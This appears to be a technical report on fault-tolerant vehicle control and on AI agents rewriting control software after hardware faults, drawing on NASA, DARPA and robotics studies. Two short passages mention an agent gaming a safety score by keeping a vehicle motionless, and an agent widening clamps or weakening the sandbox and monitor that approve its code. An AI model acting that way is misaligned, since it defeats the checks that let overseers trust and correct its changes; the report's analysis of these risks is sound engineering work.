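# AI agents that rewrite vehicle control code after a hardware fault

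## Control loops, hardware faults and the kinds of software change

Onboard software controls drones, rovers, ships and spacecraft. It reads the sensors, works out what the motors, thrusters or rudders should do, and sends them commands many times a second. Engineers write this software for a working vehicle, and often for a short list of faults as well. If a fault isn't on the list, the vehicle may need control software that nobody has written.

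Fault-tolerant control is the branch of engineering that tries to keep a damaged machine working acceptably. For more than thirty years, its methods have mostly adjusted or swapped programs that engineers prepared beforehand. Language models can now write working controllers for some robots, so an AI agent on board might be able to diagnose the damage, write a new controller, test it and put it into service while the mission continues. A self-reconfiguration is a change that a system makes to its own control software while in service. Some are far easier to trust than others.

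### The control loop

The plant is the physical thing being controlled, such as an airframe with its motors and sensors. The controller is the program that turns the sensors' measurements of the plant into commands, and the actuators (motors, thrusters, rudders, brakes) carry them out. The plant moves, the sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats. When a gust tips a drone to the left, the gyroscope measures the rotation, the controller computes a correction, the left-hand motors speed up, and the next reading shows how much of the tilt remains.

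Real autopilots stack several such loops. *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation of the open-source autopilot PX4, describes the loops for multicopters. The position error sets a desired velocity, the velocity error sets a desired acceleration and therefore a desired tilt, the tilt error sets a desired rotation rate, and the innermost controller converts the rotation rate error into motor commands. Some of these steps are purely proportional, meaning that the output is the error multiplied by a fixed number called the gain. PX4 limits the final outputs, usually to between -1 and 1, because a motor can produce only so much thrust.

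The innermost control loop has to be fast. *Aggressive Rate Loop Tuning*, in the manual for the ArduPilot autopilot, describes a loop that runs 400 times a second, or one correction every 2.5 milliseconds, and an option for very agile aircraft that runs up to 4,000 times a second, or one every 0.25 milliseconds. According to PX4's *MC Filter Tuning & Control Latency*, a single millisecond of control latency, the time from a physical disturbance until the motors react to it, can make a significant difference to flight. Software that smooths the gyroscope signal adds about 8 milliseconds of latency at a heavy setting and about 2 at a light one.

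### A vehicle that moves on one axis

A model with a single moving quantity is enough to show how a fault undoes a good controller. Let z be the vehicle's deviation from where it should be, for instance its tilt away from level in some convenient unit. It obeys

dz/dt = 2z + g·u

The left side is the rate at which the deviation changes. The term 2z describes how the vehicle moves without control. Like a broom balanced on a palm, it tips faster the further it has already tipped. The command u can take any value between -1 and 1. The effectiveness g is the push that the actuators deliver per unit of command. It is 2 when the vehicle is healthy and 1 after half the actuators have stopped working.

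The controller is u = -k·z, where k is the gain and the minus sign makes the push oppose the deviation. Put this into the first equation and, as long as the command stays within its limits, the result is

dz/dt = (2 - g·k)·z

The deviation shrinks when the bracket is negative and grows when it is positive. With k = 1.5, the healthy vehicle has 2 - 3 = -1, so the deviation halves about every 0.7 seconds. After the fault, the bracket is 2 - 1.5 = +0.5, so the deviation doubles about every 1.4 seconds. A tilt of 0.1 becomes 0.2, then 0.4, and in just under four seconds the command is stuck at its limit. The controller has no bug and its code has not changed, but the fault has changed the plant it controls.

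Because u is limited, even the full command is too weak past a certain deviation, and no program can recover the vehicle. Engineers call the states from which recovery is still possible the recoverable set.

### Faults and failures

The International Federation of Automatic Control's glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of at least one property of a system from its acceptable condition. A failure is a permanent interruption of the system's ability to perform a required function. The failure of a component can be a fault in the larger system, as when one motor on an eight-motor drone stops for good. Fault-tolerant control aims to prevent such a fault from causing the whole drone to fail. The goal is graceful degradation, in which performance drops in proportion to the damage and the system stays within its safety limits.

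A gust of wind is a disturbance, an outside input that does not change the plant itself. *A Survey on Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems* (2020) distinguishes faults by severity, treating them as changes too large for a fixed controller, which can absorb disturbances and modelling errors up to a certain size. The distinction is less sharp than this, because one family of fault-tolerant methods, described below, consists of fixed controllers.

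Hardware faults can occur in a sensor, in an actuator or in the rest of the structure. A sensor fault gives the controller wrong information about a plant that may be sound, whereas an actuator fault cuts or distorts the controller's influence on the plant. The survey's aviation examples of actuator faults include a Boeing 747 whose lower rudder ran to its full left deflection over Alaska in 2002 and a Lockheed L-1011 out of San Diego whose control surface jammed in 1977.

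Stolte (2021) reviewed 172 publications on road vehicles in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* and found that researchers often describe such faults with one formula. The plant's actual input is ε·u + u₊, where u is the intended command, ε is an effectiveness factor between 0 and 1, and u₊ is an unwanted addition. A weakened motor has ε below 1 and u₊ = 0, while a jammed one has ε = 0 and a constant u₊, so it pushes the same way whatever the controller commands. In the one-axis example, g is 2ε, and the fault reduces ε from 1 to 0.5.

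Stolte also counted which faults the field has studied. For drives and brakes, 66 publications dealt with a complete loss of torque and 54 with a reduced range of torque. Only 15 dealt with a constant unwanted torque and six with spinning or locked wheels, and faults that vary over time were rare throughout. An agent that can write something new would be most useful for these messier, less-studied faults, but there are few results from older methods to compare it with.

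### Passive and active fault-tolerant control

Passive fault-tolerant control uses one fixed controller designed to cope with a list of faults. This is easy for the one-axis vehicle, because any k above 2 makes the bracket negative for both g = 2 and g = 1. With k = 3, the deviation changes at -4 per second when the vehicle is healthy and at -1 per second after the fault, and the fault doesn't need to be detected.

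Raising k from 1.5 to 3 worsens control of the healthy vehicle. The controller amplifies sensor noise twice as much, and the longest command delay at which the healthy loop stays stable falls from about 0.38 seconds to about 0.22. The 2020 survey describes similar drawbacks in passive designs generally. They are conservative, they can settle more slowly even without a fault, and their guarantee covers only the specified faults.

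A more realistic case is a drone with one propulsion system for vertical take-off and another for forward flight, which is hardest to control when switching between them. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) treats every loss of actuator effectiveness as uncertainty about the plant's input, and derives a controller that should work despite it. In a detailed flight simulator, the controller tolerated faults better than two standard designs.

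Active fault-tolerant control detects a fault, diagnoses it and then reconfigures the controller. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) applies this approach to control allocation, the step that divides the required force or torque among the actuators. When one actuator weakens, the software redistributes its work among the others during flight.

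How much more active control can achieve than passive control depends on the machine. *Active fault tolerant control for twin wind turbine subject to asymmetric fault* (2021) found that a passive design coped only with faults smaller than 8%, while an active one handled much larger faults. That result comes from one turbine design and is weak evidence about vehicles. The comparison also favors active control, because the active controller relied on an estimate of the fault and the study did not settle how to obtain one.

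Active control is most vulnerable to errors in that estimate. According to the 2020 survey, an active system needs accurate detection, a controller that tolerates imperfect fault information, and a recovery that finishes in the time available. A false alarm can prompt a harmful correction to a healthy vehicle. Hybrid schemes ease the time limit by using a passive controller to hold the vehicle in a safe condition while the diagnosis runs, then switching to a better-suited controller once reliable information is available. This arrangement is the natural one for a language model because the model is slow.

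### What an AI agent is, and how slow it is

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It can read telemetry (the measurements a vehicle records about itself), write code, run tests, read the results and try again. Control engineering also uses the word "loop", but a vehicle's control loop runs much faster than an agent's.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models control robot bodies, most of them simulated. Real-time control of the study's legged robots would need about 83 decisions a second, but the models, answering without extended reasoning, made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Many tests would have failed on speed alone, so the researchers paused the simulator between answers, which is impossible with a damaged aircraft in flight.

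Stronger models are still too slow to run a flight control loop. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) describes an Nvidia test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 18.6 seconds per inference when it controlled a simulated robot directly, while specialised robot models needed only milliseconds. Astra still succeeded 66% of the time, against 37% and 28% for the two specialised models that Nvidia ran itself, so a slow model can still do well at manipulation. The same delay would ruin flight, because an autopilot running at 400 cycles a second completes more than 7,000 cycles in 18.6 seconds. It would also make the sluggish one-axis vehicle unstable, since no value of k keeps that vehicle stable once the delay reaches half a second.

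Model size is a second obstacle. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot. A vehicle therefore needs either a smaller model on board or a radio link to a larger one.

A language model that is too slow to run in the fast control loop can instead write the program that runs there. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) describes a system for a simulated robot arm in which a Python controller runs at full speed during each trial. Between trials, the language model uses images and logs to identify the likely cause of the failure, then writes a new version of the controller. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026), one model writes the controller and another improves it against a suite of automated tests. The finished code then runs with no language model at all.

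Less drastic separation also helps. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. New control tools let it send several commands without waiting for a new model response before each one. With the same model, the median time per attempt fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with what else is known about these systems.

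None of these set-ups had to keep a vehicle from falling while the model ran. Kumar's arm got a new trial after each failure. During a mission, the old controller or a substitute has to keep the damaged vehicle under control until the agent finishes.

### Five kinds of software change

An agent that finds a controller unsuitable for a damaged vehicle can change the software in several ways, which differ in the range of control behavior they allow and in how much someone has to check before trusting the result.

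| Kind of change | What changes | Example on the one-axis vehicle | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retuning parameters | Numbers in an existing program | Raise k from 1.5 to 3 | The permitted range of each number |
| Switching to a stored controller | Which finished program runs | Load a "half power" program written before launch | Each stored program and the rule for switching |
| Relearning the plant model and recomputing the control law | The estimate of the plant, and the commands that a fixed formula derives from it | Estimate g from recent motion and set k = 3/g | The estimator, the formula and the effect of a wrong estimate |
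| Writing new control code | The program itself | Write a routine that swings a cargo arm to shift the vehicle's weight | The whole new program on the damaged plant |
| Changing the monitor or the repair process | The software that limits and approves controllers | Double the deviation at which a safety program steps in | Every later change that the altered process would let through |

Retuning can only produce another controller in the same family, so it is easy to check. For the one-axis vehicle, checking that g·k > 2 is enough for any combination of gain and damage, apart from the effects of delay and the command limit. PX4 already exposes its gains as named parameters.

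A stored controller can have a completely different structure, so switching allows a wider range of control behaviour. Engineers have time to test each controller before launch. They must also test the switching itself, because alternating rapidly between two controllers can destabilise a plant that either one alone would keep steady. Designers therefore set a minimum dwell time between switches. The library covers only the faults that engineers anticipated.

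Relearning the model removes that restriction for any fault the model can represent. The rule k = 3/g gives the one-axis vehicle the same -1 per second for any level of damage, including levels nobody listed, until the command reaches its limit. But the controller now depends on an accurate estimate of g. If the software overestimates g by more than half, the gain is too low and the deviation grows, so the check has to cover the data as well as the formula.

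By writing new code, the agent can change the program's logic. In Kumar's experiments, an arm had to stack one cube on another but kept missing by several centimetres because the formula that converted camera pixels into positions had a wrong sign. No change to the existing gains could have fixed that formula. The first seven versions of the controller adjusted its behaviour to compensate for the error, and none succeeded. The success rate rose to 33% once the agent found and corrected the sign, and to 70% after further corrections to the vision code.

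Pilots have improvised at this level by hand. When a control surface jammed on the L-1011, the crew used the engines instead to control pitch. They ran the tail engine at full power, throttled back the wing engines, and landed with everyone unharmed.

The same freedom makes new code hard to check. No inequality covers all the programs an agent might write, so each one must be checked separately. Kumar acknowledges that the space of possible programs is large enough for a model to produce incorrect or unsafe ones, and uses several safeguards. A sandbox (an isolated environment) tests whether new code compiles and loads, limits clamp every movement, and the system returns to the previous working controller if the code is unusable. An error during a trial produces a zero command.

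These measures suit an arm bolted to a table but not the one-axis vehicle. With a zero command, the vehicle's deviation grows faster than it did under the unsuitable controller. The previous working controller, with k = 1.5, is no longer suitable because of the fault.

A change to the monitor or the repair process does not directly move the vehicle. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the vehicle and intervenes when a safety limit is threatened. A promotion gate is a test that new software must pass before it may replace the version in use. In Kumar's system, the agent would make this kind of change by widening the clamps or weakening the sandbox, and every later controller would then face looser checks. Hardware damage can justify changing the monitor, because one set for healthy actuators may step in too late once half of them are gone, and this makes it hard to forbid such changes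 outright.

The ranking reflects how much effort it takes to check a change, not how much harm a mistake could do. For example, setting k to -3 would topple the vehicle as surely as a faulty program would.

### Cases on the border

A neural network controller that keeps learning in flight is hard to classify. Its program, a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, stays the same and only the numbers in it (the weights) change, so the change is formally retuning. But k is a single number with a plain meaning, whereas a network can have millions of weights with no plain meaning, and new weights can produce behaviour as unfamiliar as a new program would. Classifying the change as a parameter update therefore doesn't indicate how hard it is to check.

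A better test is whether the designers bounded the possible results in advance. Suppose the network may only add a correction between -0.1 and 0.1 to the command -3z. On the damaged vehicle, dz/dt then equals -z plus a term between -0.1 and 0.1. From a small starting tilt, the deviation settles within 0.1 of zero whatever the network's weights are, so an engineer can treat the learning as retuning. If the network can instead set u anywhere in its range, engineers should review its updates as carefully as new code. If the network only predicts the plant's motion and a fixed formula derives the commands, its learning counts as relearning the model.

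Berman and colleagues also had the language model train a controller instead of writing one. For the legged robots, the model chose the reward, the training environment and the network's architecture. This counts as writing new code, even though it produces a file of weights, because the agent wrote the program that determined what the network would learn. On simple control tasks, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a controller than when they wrote one directly in Python.

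A change can also be larger than it looks. Turning on ArduPilot's fast-loop option changes a single numbered setting, but it moves attitude control into a separate process that runs at a different rate, which is in effect a switch to a different stored controller. By contrast, PX4 scales some gains with airspeed many times a second, but this is not a software change because it follows a rule that engineers wrote beforehand.

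New code can also sit above the fast loop. In the humanoid benchmark that Laurente-Ticong describes, each model wrote and ran programs to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. An error in those programs could send the robot to the wrong place or break a dish, but the balance controller stayed unchanged. After a hardware fault, the balance controller may also need to change because it may no longer fit the machine.

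## Graceful degradation and what adaptation achieves without new code

An engineer deciding whether a damaged vehicle needs a new program has to know how well the vehicle could still perform and how close older methods come to that. The target is graceful degradation, which needs a more exact definition than "getting worse slowly".

### Performance as a function of damage

Let d be the damage, from 0 for a healthy vehicle to 1 for one whose actuators have all stopped working. Let P(d) be the remaining performance as a share of healthy performance. The vehicle degrades gracefully up to damage level D if, for every d up to D, it stays within its safety limits and P has no sudden drops. More precisely, the second condition means there is a modest constant L such that extra damage of size Δ reduces performance by at most L·Δ. With L = 1, a vehicle that loses a quarter of its actuators loses at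 most a quarter of its performance. The safety limits are a constraint, so better performance can't make up for violating them.

A natural measure of the one-axis vehicle's performance is the largest deviation from which it recovers. The full command outweighs the tipping term 2z only while z is below g/2, so the physical limit is 1 for the healthy vehicle and 0.5 after half the actuators stop. The control software can have a much lower limit.

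| Effectiveness lost | Physical limit | Fixed k = 1.5 | Fixed k = 3 | k = 3/g, with g relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three quarters | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each fixed controller matches the physical limit until g·k drops to 2, then loses everything at once because even a tiny deviation grows. This happens when a third of the effectiveness is gone for k = 1.5, and when two thirds is gone for k = 3. The controller that relearns g follows the limit all the way down, as long as its estimate is good enough.

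### Robust, fail-safe and fail-operational

A system that degrades gracefully keeps doing as much of its task as the damage permits. Three related terms describe different goals. A robust system shows no visible loss, so P(d) stays close to 1 for the damage its designers allowed for. A fail-safe system stops its task and moves to a state in which it can do no harm. A fail-operational system continues its task after a specified fault, usually because it has spare hardware.

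The right goal depends on whether the vehicle has a safe state to go to, as a car usually does. If a drive motor fails, the car needs enough steering and braking to reach the hard shoulder. Once it is parked there, nothing is urgent, so a slow AI agent could spend an hour on its software. But the car has to remain operational for the last half-minute of driving, since stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe.

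An aeroplane has no fail-safe state in the air because it has to fly under control until it lands. After a fault, it can either carry on as before or carry on with reduced performance, for instance with gentler turns and a longer runway.

A spacecraft in safe mode switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. It still has to control its orientation, because panels that drift away from the Sun stop supplying power. Safe mode can therefore give engineers days to think only if the fault has not disabled the sensors and thrusters that safe mode uses. During a landing, or an engine burn that must put the spacecraft into orbit, waiting would lose the mission, so the spacecraft, like the aeroplane, cannot stop and wait for help.

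### Scores that a motionless vehicle cannot win

If a test counts only violations of safety limits, a drone that never takes off gets a perfect score. A protective shield on one robot scored well in this way, by stopping the robot. An AI agent that rewrites code until a test score improves could easily arrive at the same solution.

The simplest remedy is to score the task as well. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, did this when it planned a programme on damaged vehicles. Its call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), based the evaluation on both the time to complete a course and the number of upsets and failures. Completion time alone would reward reckless driving, and counting only upsets would reward driving very slowly.

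Time spent inside limits works as a measure when an idle vehicle would drift out of them. A rover on flat ground can score by switching off its motors, but a boat that has to hold its place beside another boat in wind and current can't.

Recovery time, measured from the onset of the fault until the vehicle returns within the limits, is the most important measure of performance in the first seconds. Comparing recovery times requires a rule for runs in which the vehicle never recovers. If the average excludes those runs, a controller that fails every difficult case can appear faster than one that recovers slowly in all of them.

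Performance can also drop in ways the chosen score doesn't measure. *Constraint-Unified MPC for Over-Actuated Surface Vehicles with Post-Detection Fault Reconfiguration* (2026) describes tests of a small boat on Lake Zürich. The researchers set the boat's commanded speed around a square course to 0.6 metres per second with all thrusters working, 0.5 with one disabled and 0.4 with two disabled. Slowing down is sensible after damage, but it makes accurate steering easier, so the position errors alone would understate the loss of performance.

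### Retuning in flight: NASA's F-15

NASA tried the first kind of change, retuning, on a crewed aircraft in 2006. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the aircraft, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. A fixed control law calculated the commands to the control surfaces, and three small neural networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. Each correction was a sum of signals, such as the pilot's command and the current error, multiplied by adjustable weights. The software updated the weights 80 times a second whenever the aircraft's motion differed enough from that of a reference model, without diagnosing the cause. Limits on the weights restricted the size of the corrections.

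To simulate damage, the flight computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick then produced half the expected pitching moment, and the aircraft rolled more than it pitched.

Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). For precise tracking, both gave the healthy aircraft a 2. With the stabilator frozen and no adaptation, they rated it between 3 and 5. With adaptation, one pilot found the aircraft less sluggish in pitch, and in that case the unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30%. But the other pilot rated the roll control 7 in two of his three tests after running into pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response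 and make the swings worse.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to individual weights. One weight in the pitch network had grown, which reduced an unwanted coupling but distorted the roll response. Increasing a weight in the roll network would have corrected the distortion, but that weight barely changed. The designers had given the learning process a dead zone, a range of small errors that it ignored, to keep it from constantly adapting to a healthy aircraft. They had set the threshold at 120% of the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres without a failure. The roll errors stayed below this threshold during the oscillation.

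A follow-up paper by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, describes a second flaw. One input to the networks was the output of the ordinary error-correcting controller. This signal grew with the same error that drove the learning, so its weight tended to keep growing, which raised the controller's gain. The link between the networks and the flight computer added a delay of four or five cycles, or 50 to 63 milliseconds. The combination of high gain and delay caused oscillation, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster.

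The redesigned version dropped that input, used a single smaller dead zone for each axis, slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres and let unneeded weights decay. When the pilot banked from side to side with the stabilator frozen, the largest roll rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, no better with the first adaptive version, and 7 with the redesigned one. The average rating for precise tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first version and 3 with the redesigned one.

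These averages come from very few flights. The first two match the individual ratings in the earlier report, where the 4 is the average of three ratings (5, 3 and 4) and the 5 is the average of two (3 and 7). Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive rating would need more data. The pilots were also adapting. Without adaptation in the software, the same pilot gave a 5 on one day and a 3 on another, and had learned in between to fly the damaged aircraft. The roll rate errors are better evidence that the redesign worked.

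The part of this history most relevant to AI agents is that engineers fixed the adaptation on the ground, between flights, by rewriting the learning process. No weight update could have resized the dead zone or removed the troublesome input.

### Choosing from a map: the six-legged robot

The second kind of change, switching to a stored controller, can cover faults that engineers did not foresee if the library of controllers is large enough. Cully and colleagues (2015) showed this with a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. They began with a simulation of the undamaged robot and used a search algorithm to fill a map with about 13,000 ways of walking, sorted by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. For each combination of leg contact times, the algorithm kept the fastest way of walking it found.

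After the researchers damaged the real robot, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured how fast it actually moved. The software then revised its predictions for similar gaits and picked the next gait to try. The search ended when the best gait so far reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any other gait. The robot usually found a gait that compensated for the damage, even a missing leg, in under two minutes, without ever identifying which leg was damaged. Nobody had written a gait for a missing leg, but the map contained gaits that hardly used that leg.

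Building such a map takes a lot of computing before the mission. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) avoids this by training a network to recognise the type of damage and choose a suitable gait in a single trial. If the damage is outside its training, the network is expected to choose the nearest known type. That may work for a limping robot, but the researchers had not yet tried the method on physical hardware.

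Trial and error also needs a vehicle that can survive its errors. A walking robot that picks a bad gait wastes a few seconds, but an aircraft near the ground may not survive one bad trial. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) points out that many learning methods need someone to return the robot to its starting position between trials, which is impossible when the robot is stranded, and that a wrong decision can damage the robot further.

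*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that methods which adjust behaviour directly often depend on the damaged robot still resembling its simulation. Methods in which the robot learns a new model of itself can handle larger changes, but they need more data, and a falling vehicle has little time to collect it.

### Relearning the model: DARPA's tests on land

DARPA's Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme aimed at the third kind of change. In its 2021 call, DARPA asked for software that continually compares a vehicle's behaviour with a learned model, detects differences that could threaten stability, and updates the control law in real time. DARPA ruled out exhaustive training on the damage beforehand because the software had to handle unexpected changes. It planned 48 months of work in three phases, starting with a small tracked Army robot, then something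 like an electric pick-up truck, and finally a system of military relevance. The planned hindrances for the robot included weaker actuators, missing sensors, and a water tank on its back that testers could drain remotely.

A robot can adapt to a fault by relearning only a few numbers. *MAGIC-VFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) represents the robot's response as a table of four numbers, which describe how the forward and turning commands each affect forward speed and turning rate. If the right track weakens, a pure forward command also turns the robot to the right. The software detects the unexpected turn, updates the four numbers and changes the commands to compensate.

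The team's cleanest test was indoors at Caltech, where a robot drove figures of eight while software repeatedly cut the speed of its right track by 70% without informing the controller. The typical position error was 10.2 centimetres with a fixed controller, 7.9 with one that relearned the four numbers, and 7.0 when a neural network also used camera images of the ground. Adaptation improved tracking, but the fixed controller could still steer the robot despite a severe fault.

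In 2023 the researchers tested the four-number version at Sandia National Laboratories, where a person drove the robot through obstacles by joystick. On one winding course, the robot had about 25 centimetres to spare on each side while the testers secretly weakened its tracks. Over four runs of each exercise, the errors in forward speed and turning rate were 19% to 64% lower with the LINC software than without it.

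Those percentages are not directly comparable. Lupu and colleagues measured the error without LINC against the driver's joystick command, but measured the error with LINC against a path from a planning program, which could choose a path that the damaged robot was able to follow. On the winding track, the robot also moved about 2.5 times more slowly with LINC on, which they attribute to the software's priority on safety. Slowing down may have been right in a narrow passage, but DARPA planned to score completion time as well as upsets, and the slower driving made completion time worse.

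DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) reports that high winds damaged the treads of one robot in the programme, and the robot unexpectedly positioned its body like a sail so that the wind helped push it up a slope to the finish. A single anecdote without measurements proves little, but it suggests that a program with a fixed structure can find a manoeuvre its designers never thought of, if its existing commands are enough to carry it out.

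### The boat tests

The next phase of LINC used boats. Aurora Flight Sciences, a subsidiary of Boeing, worked with two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on an adaptive controller called FALCON. In late 2025, the team paired a 1.5-metre uncrewed boat with a 5-metre one and had them hold position relative to each other, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea. The hazards were wind, thruster failure and simulated Venturi effects, the forces that pull two hulls together when water speeds up between them.

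Aurora Flight Sciences compared manual control with two levels of automation. In AI-assisted mode, a person steered while the software compensated for the hazards. In AI-guided mode, the person set the desired speed and position and the software drove. The boat spent 63% of the time in the safe zone under manual control, 82% in assisted mode and 94% in guided mode. Guided mode cut the average recovery time after a hazard by 61%. Assisted mode cut it by 34%, according to the trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology, but Aurora's account doesn't include that figure.

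The measures are well chosen, since a boat that did nothing would drift out of the safe zone. But Aurora does not give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how much the percentages would vary from day to day. More importantly, the baseline was a human at the controls. An ordinary autopilot without adaptation might also have beaten a person at the tedious job of holding position, so the published figures can't separate the benefit of adaptation from that of automation.

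Another boat test suggests that a carefully designed fixed controller can handle a partial thruster failure nearly as well as an adaptive one. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024) compared three controllers on a small boat whose left thruster delivered only half the commanded force. The heading error was 27.7 degrees with a basic fixed controller, 17.5 with a better fixed controller and 17.6 with an adaptive one. The adaptive controller kept speed slightly better, with an error of 0.11 metres per second against 0.13.

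Adaptation probably matters more when several things go wrong together. In Tech Briefs' video about the programme, *LINCing on the Charles River for AI-Enabled Safety Control Tests*, a speaker describes a supply-transfer test with thruster failures, simulated forces between the boats and a bucket dragging in the water. The speaker says the baseline controller could not recover, while the LINC controller recovered quickly and finished the mission. Unlike the percentages from late 2025, this result compares two controllers, but it comes from a single scenario without published measurements. During the same tests, one thruster wore out and stopped, an unplanned failure of the kind the software is meant to handle.

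Wylie (2024) reported in *Vehicle Control* that this phase would include four demonstrations about six months apart, starting in late 2024. Aurora planned its next demonstration for summer 2026, which would be the last of the four if the schedule held.

### Faults that leave a need for new code

A damaged vehicle doesn't need new code if some setting of its existing program, or another program already in storage, would keep it within its limits. It does need a way to find the right setting or program quickly. Existing code can handle weak motors, slipping tracks and many jammed control surfaces, as long as the remaining actuators are strong enough, because a few numbers can describe the damage.

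The one-axis vehicle fails the test if it loses all its actuators. Then g is 0 and the deviation obeys dz/dt = 2z, so it keeps growing, and neither retuning nor a perfect estimate of g can stop it. But if the vehicle carries a cargo arm, and swinging the arm shifts its weight enough to give a push of up to 0.4, a routine that moves the arm against the tilt can bring the vehicle back from any deviation below 0.2. That is a fifth of what the healthy vehicle could handle.

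The arm needs new code only because nobody connected it to the controller beforehand. If the designers had listed it as a spare actuator, relearning the model would have been enough. The crew of the L-1011 with the jammed control surface had the same kind of problem, and they used the engines to control pitch. New code is most valuable for faults like these, where working hardware could do the job but the existing software can't use it that way.

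Sensor faults can leave a similar gap. DARPA warns in its call that a common form of adaptive control does not distinguish a damaged plant from a damaged sensor, and that adapting to a false reading can itself cause damage. If a gyroscope fails, the vehicle may be able to recover the missing measurements from cameras and accelerometers. A stored routine can do this if someone has written one. Otherwise the vehicle needs a new program to estimate its motion, which retuning the controller cannot supply.

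On the F-15, the adaptation itself was at fault. The aircraft's learning process had the wrong inputs and thresholds for a frozen stabilator, and further learning with them made the handling worse. An agent able to rewrite that process in flight could in principle have made the changes that NASA's engineers made on the ground. But changes to the repair process are the hardest kind to check, and the engineers had simulators, flight records and time to check theirs.

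It is hard to judge from the experiments how often real damage falls into these groups, because researchers used software to imitate faults. The software reduced a track's speed at Caltech, set thruster commands to zero on Lake Zürich, and held a healthy stabilator still on the F-15. These methods are safe and repeatable, but they produce faults that a few numbers can describe, the kind adaptive controllers handle best. A collision that bends a propeller shaft, shakes a sensor loose and shifts the cargo would be a harder test, and would better show how much adaptation leaves for a code-writing agent to fix.

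## Diagnosing the damage before changing the software

Before an AI agent can repair a damaged vehicle's software, it has to find out what broke. Engineers divide this work into three steps. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation finds the faulty part, and identification measures the size of the fault. For a drone, the results might be "the flight is abnormal", "the rear left motor is weak" and "that motor delivers 60% of its normal thrust". *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) covers all three steps for rotor faults, using a neural network and data from real flights.

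Some repairs need less diagnosis than this. The six-legged robot that searched a map of gaits recovered without identifying which leg was damaged. An agent that rewrites a controller usually needs more, because it has to identify which of the controller's assumptions no longer holds.

### Residuals

Diagnosis often starts from a residual, the difference between what the sensors report and what a model of the healthy vehicle predicts. Suppose the one-axis vehicle has a deviation z of 0.1 and the command acting on it is u = -0.15. The software then works as follows:

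1. The healthy model, with g = 2, predicts a rate of change of 2 × 0.1 + 2 × (-0.15) = -0.1 per second, so the vehicle should be righting itself.
2. Successive sensor readings show +0.05 per second, so it is actually tipping further.
3. The residual is 0.05 - (-0.1) = 0.15.
4. The software compares the residual with a threshold, which engineers set above the residuals that noise and gusts normally cause.

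A low threshold causes false alarms, while a high one hides real faults, as the dead zone did on NASA's F-15.

A loss of effectiveness produces a residual of (g - 2)·u, so dividing the residual by the command and adding 2 gives g. Here g = 2 + 0.15/(-0.15) = 1, which means half the effectiveness is gone. But when u is zero, the residual is zero whatever g is, so a vehicle that needs no correction can lose half its actuators without any sign of it in the data.

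A gust can also produce a residual of 0.15, but over several seconds that residual doesn't rise and fall with the command. Software can use such patterns to test several explanations side by side. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) represents an actuator fault as a factor between 0 and 1, much like the ε introduced earlier, and runs one observer (a program that estimates the vehicle's state) for the healthy case and another for each actuator that might be faulty. If the measurements fall outside what an observer's assumption allows, the software can rule that assumption out.

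### When a broken sensor looks like a broken actuator

Suppose the tilt sensor on the healthy one-axis vehicle starts to read 0.1 too high. The reading y is z + 0.1, and substituting this into the vehicle's equation gives

dy/dt = 2y + 2u - 0.2

Suppose instead that the sensor is sound but the actuators add an unwanted constant push equivalent to a command of -0.1. The reading then obeys the same equation. A sudden sensor fault makes the reading jump at once, whereas an unwanted push takes time to move the vehicle, so a fast recorder could catch the difference. If the fault develops slowly, the readings and commands alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

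The software should add 0.1 to every command to correct the actuator fault, but subtract 0.1 from every reading to correct the sensor fault. If an agent blames the actuators when the sensor is at fault, the reading settles at zero while the vehicle settles at a real tilt of -0.1. The agent's records would show success, because the only instrument that could reveal the error is the faulty sensor.

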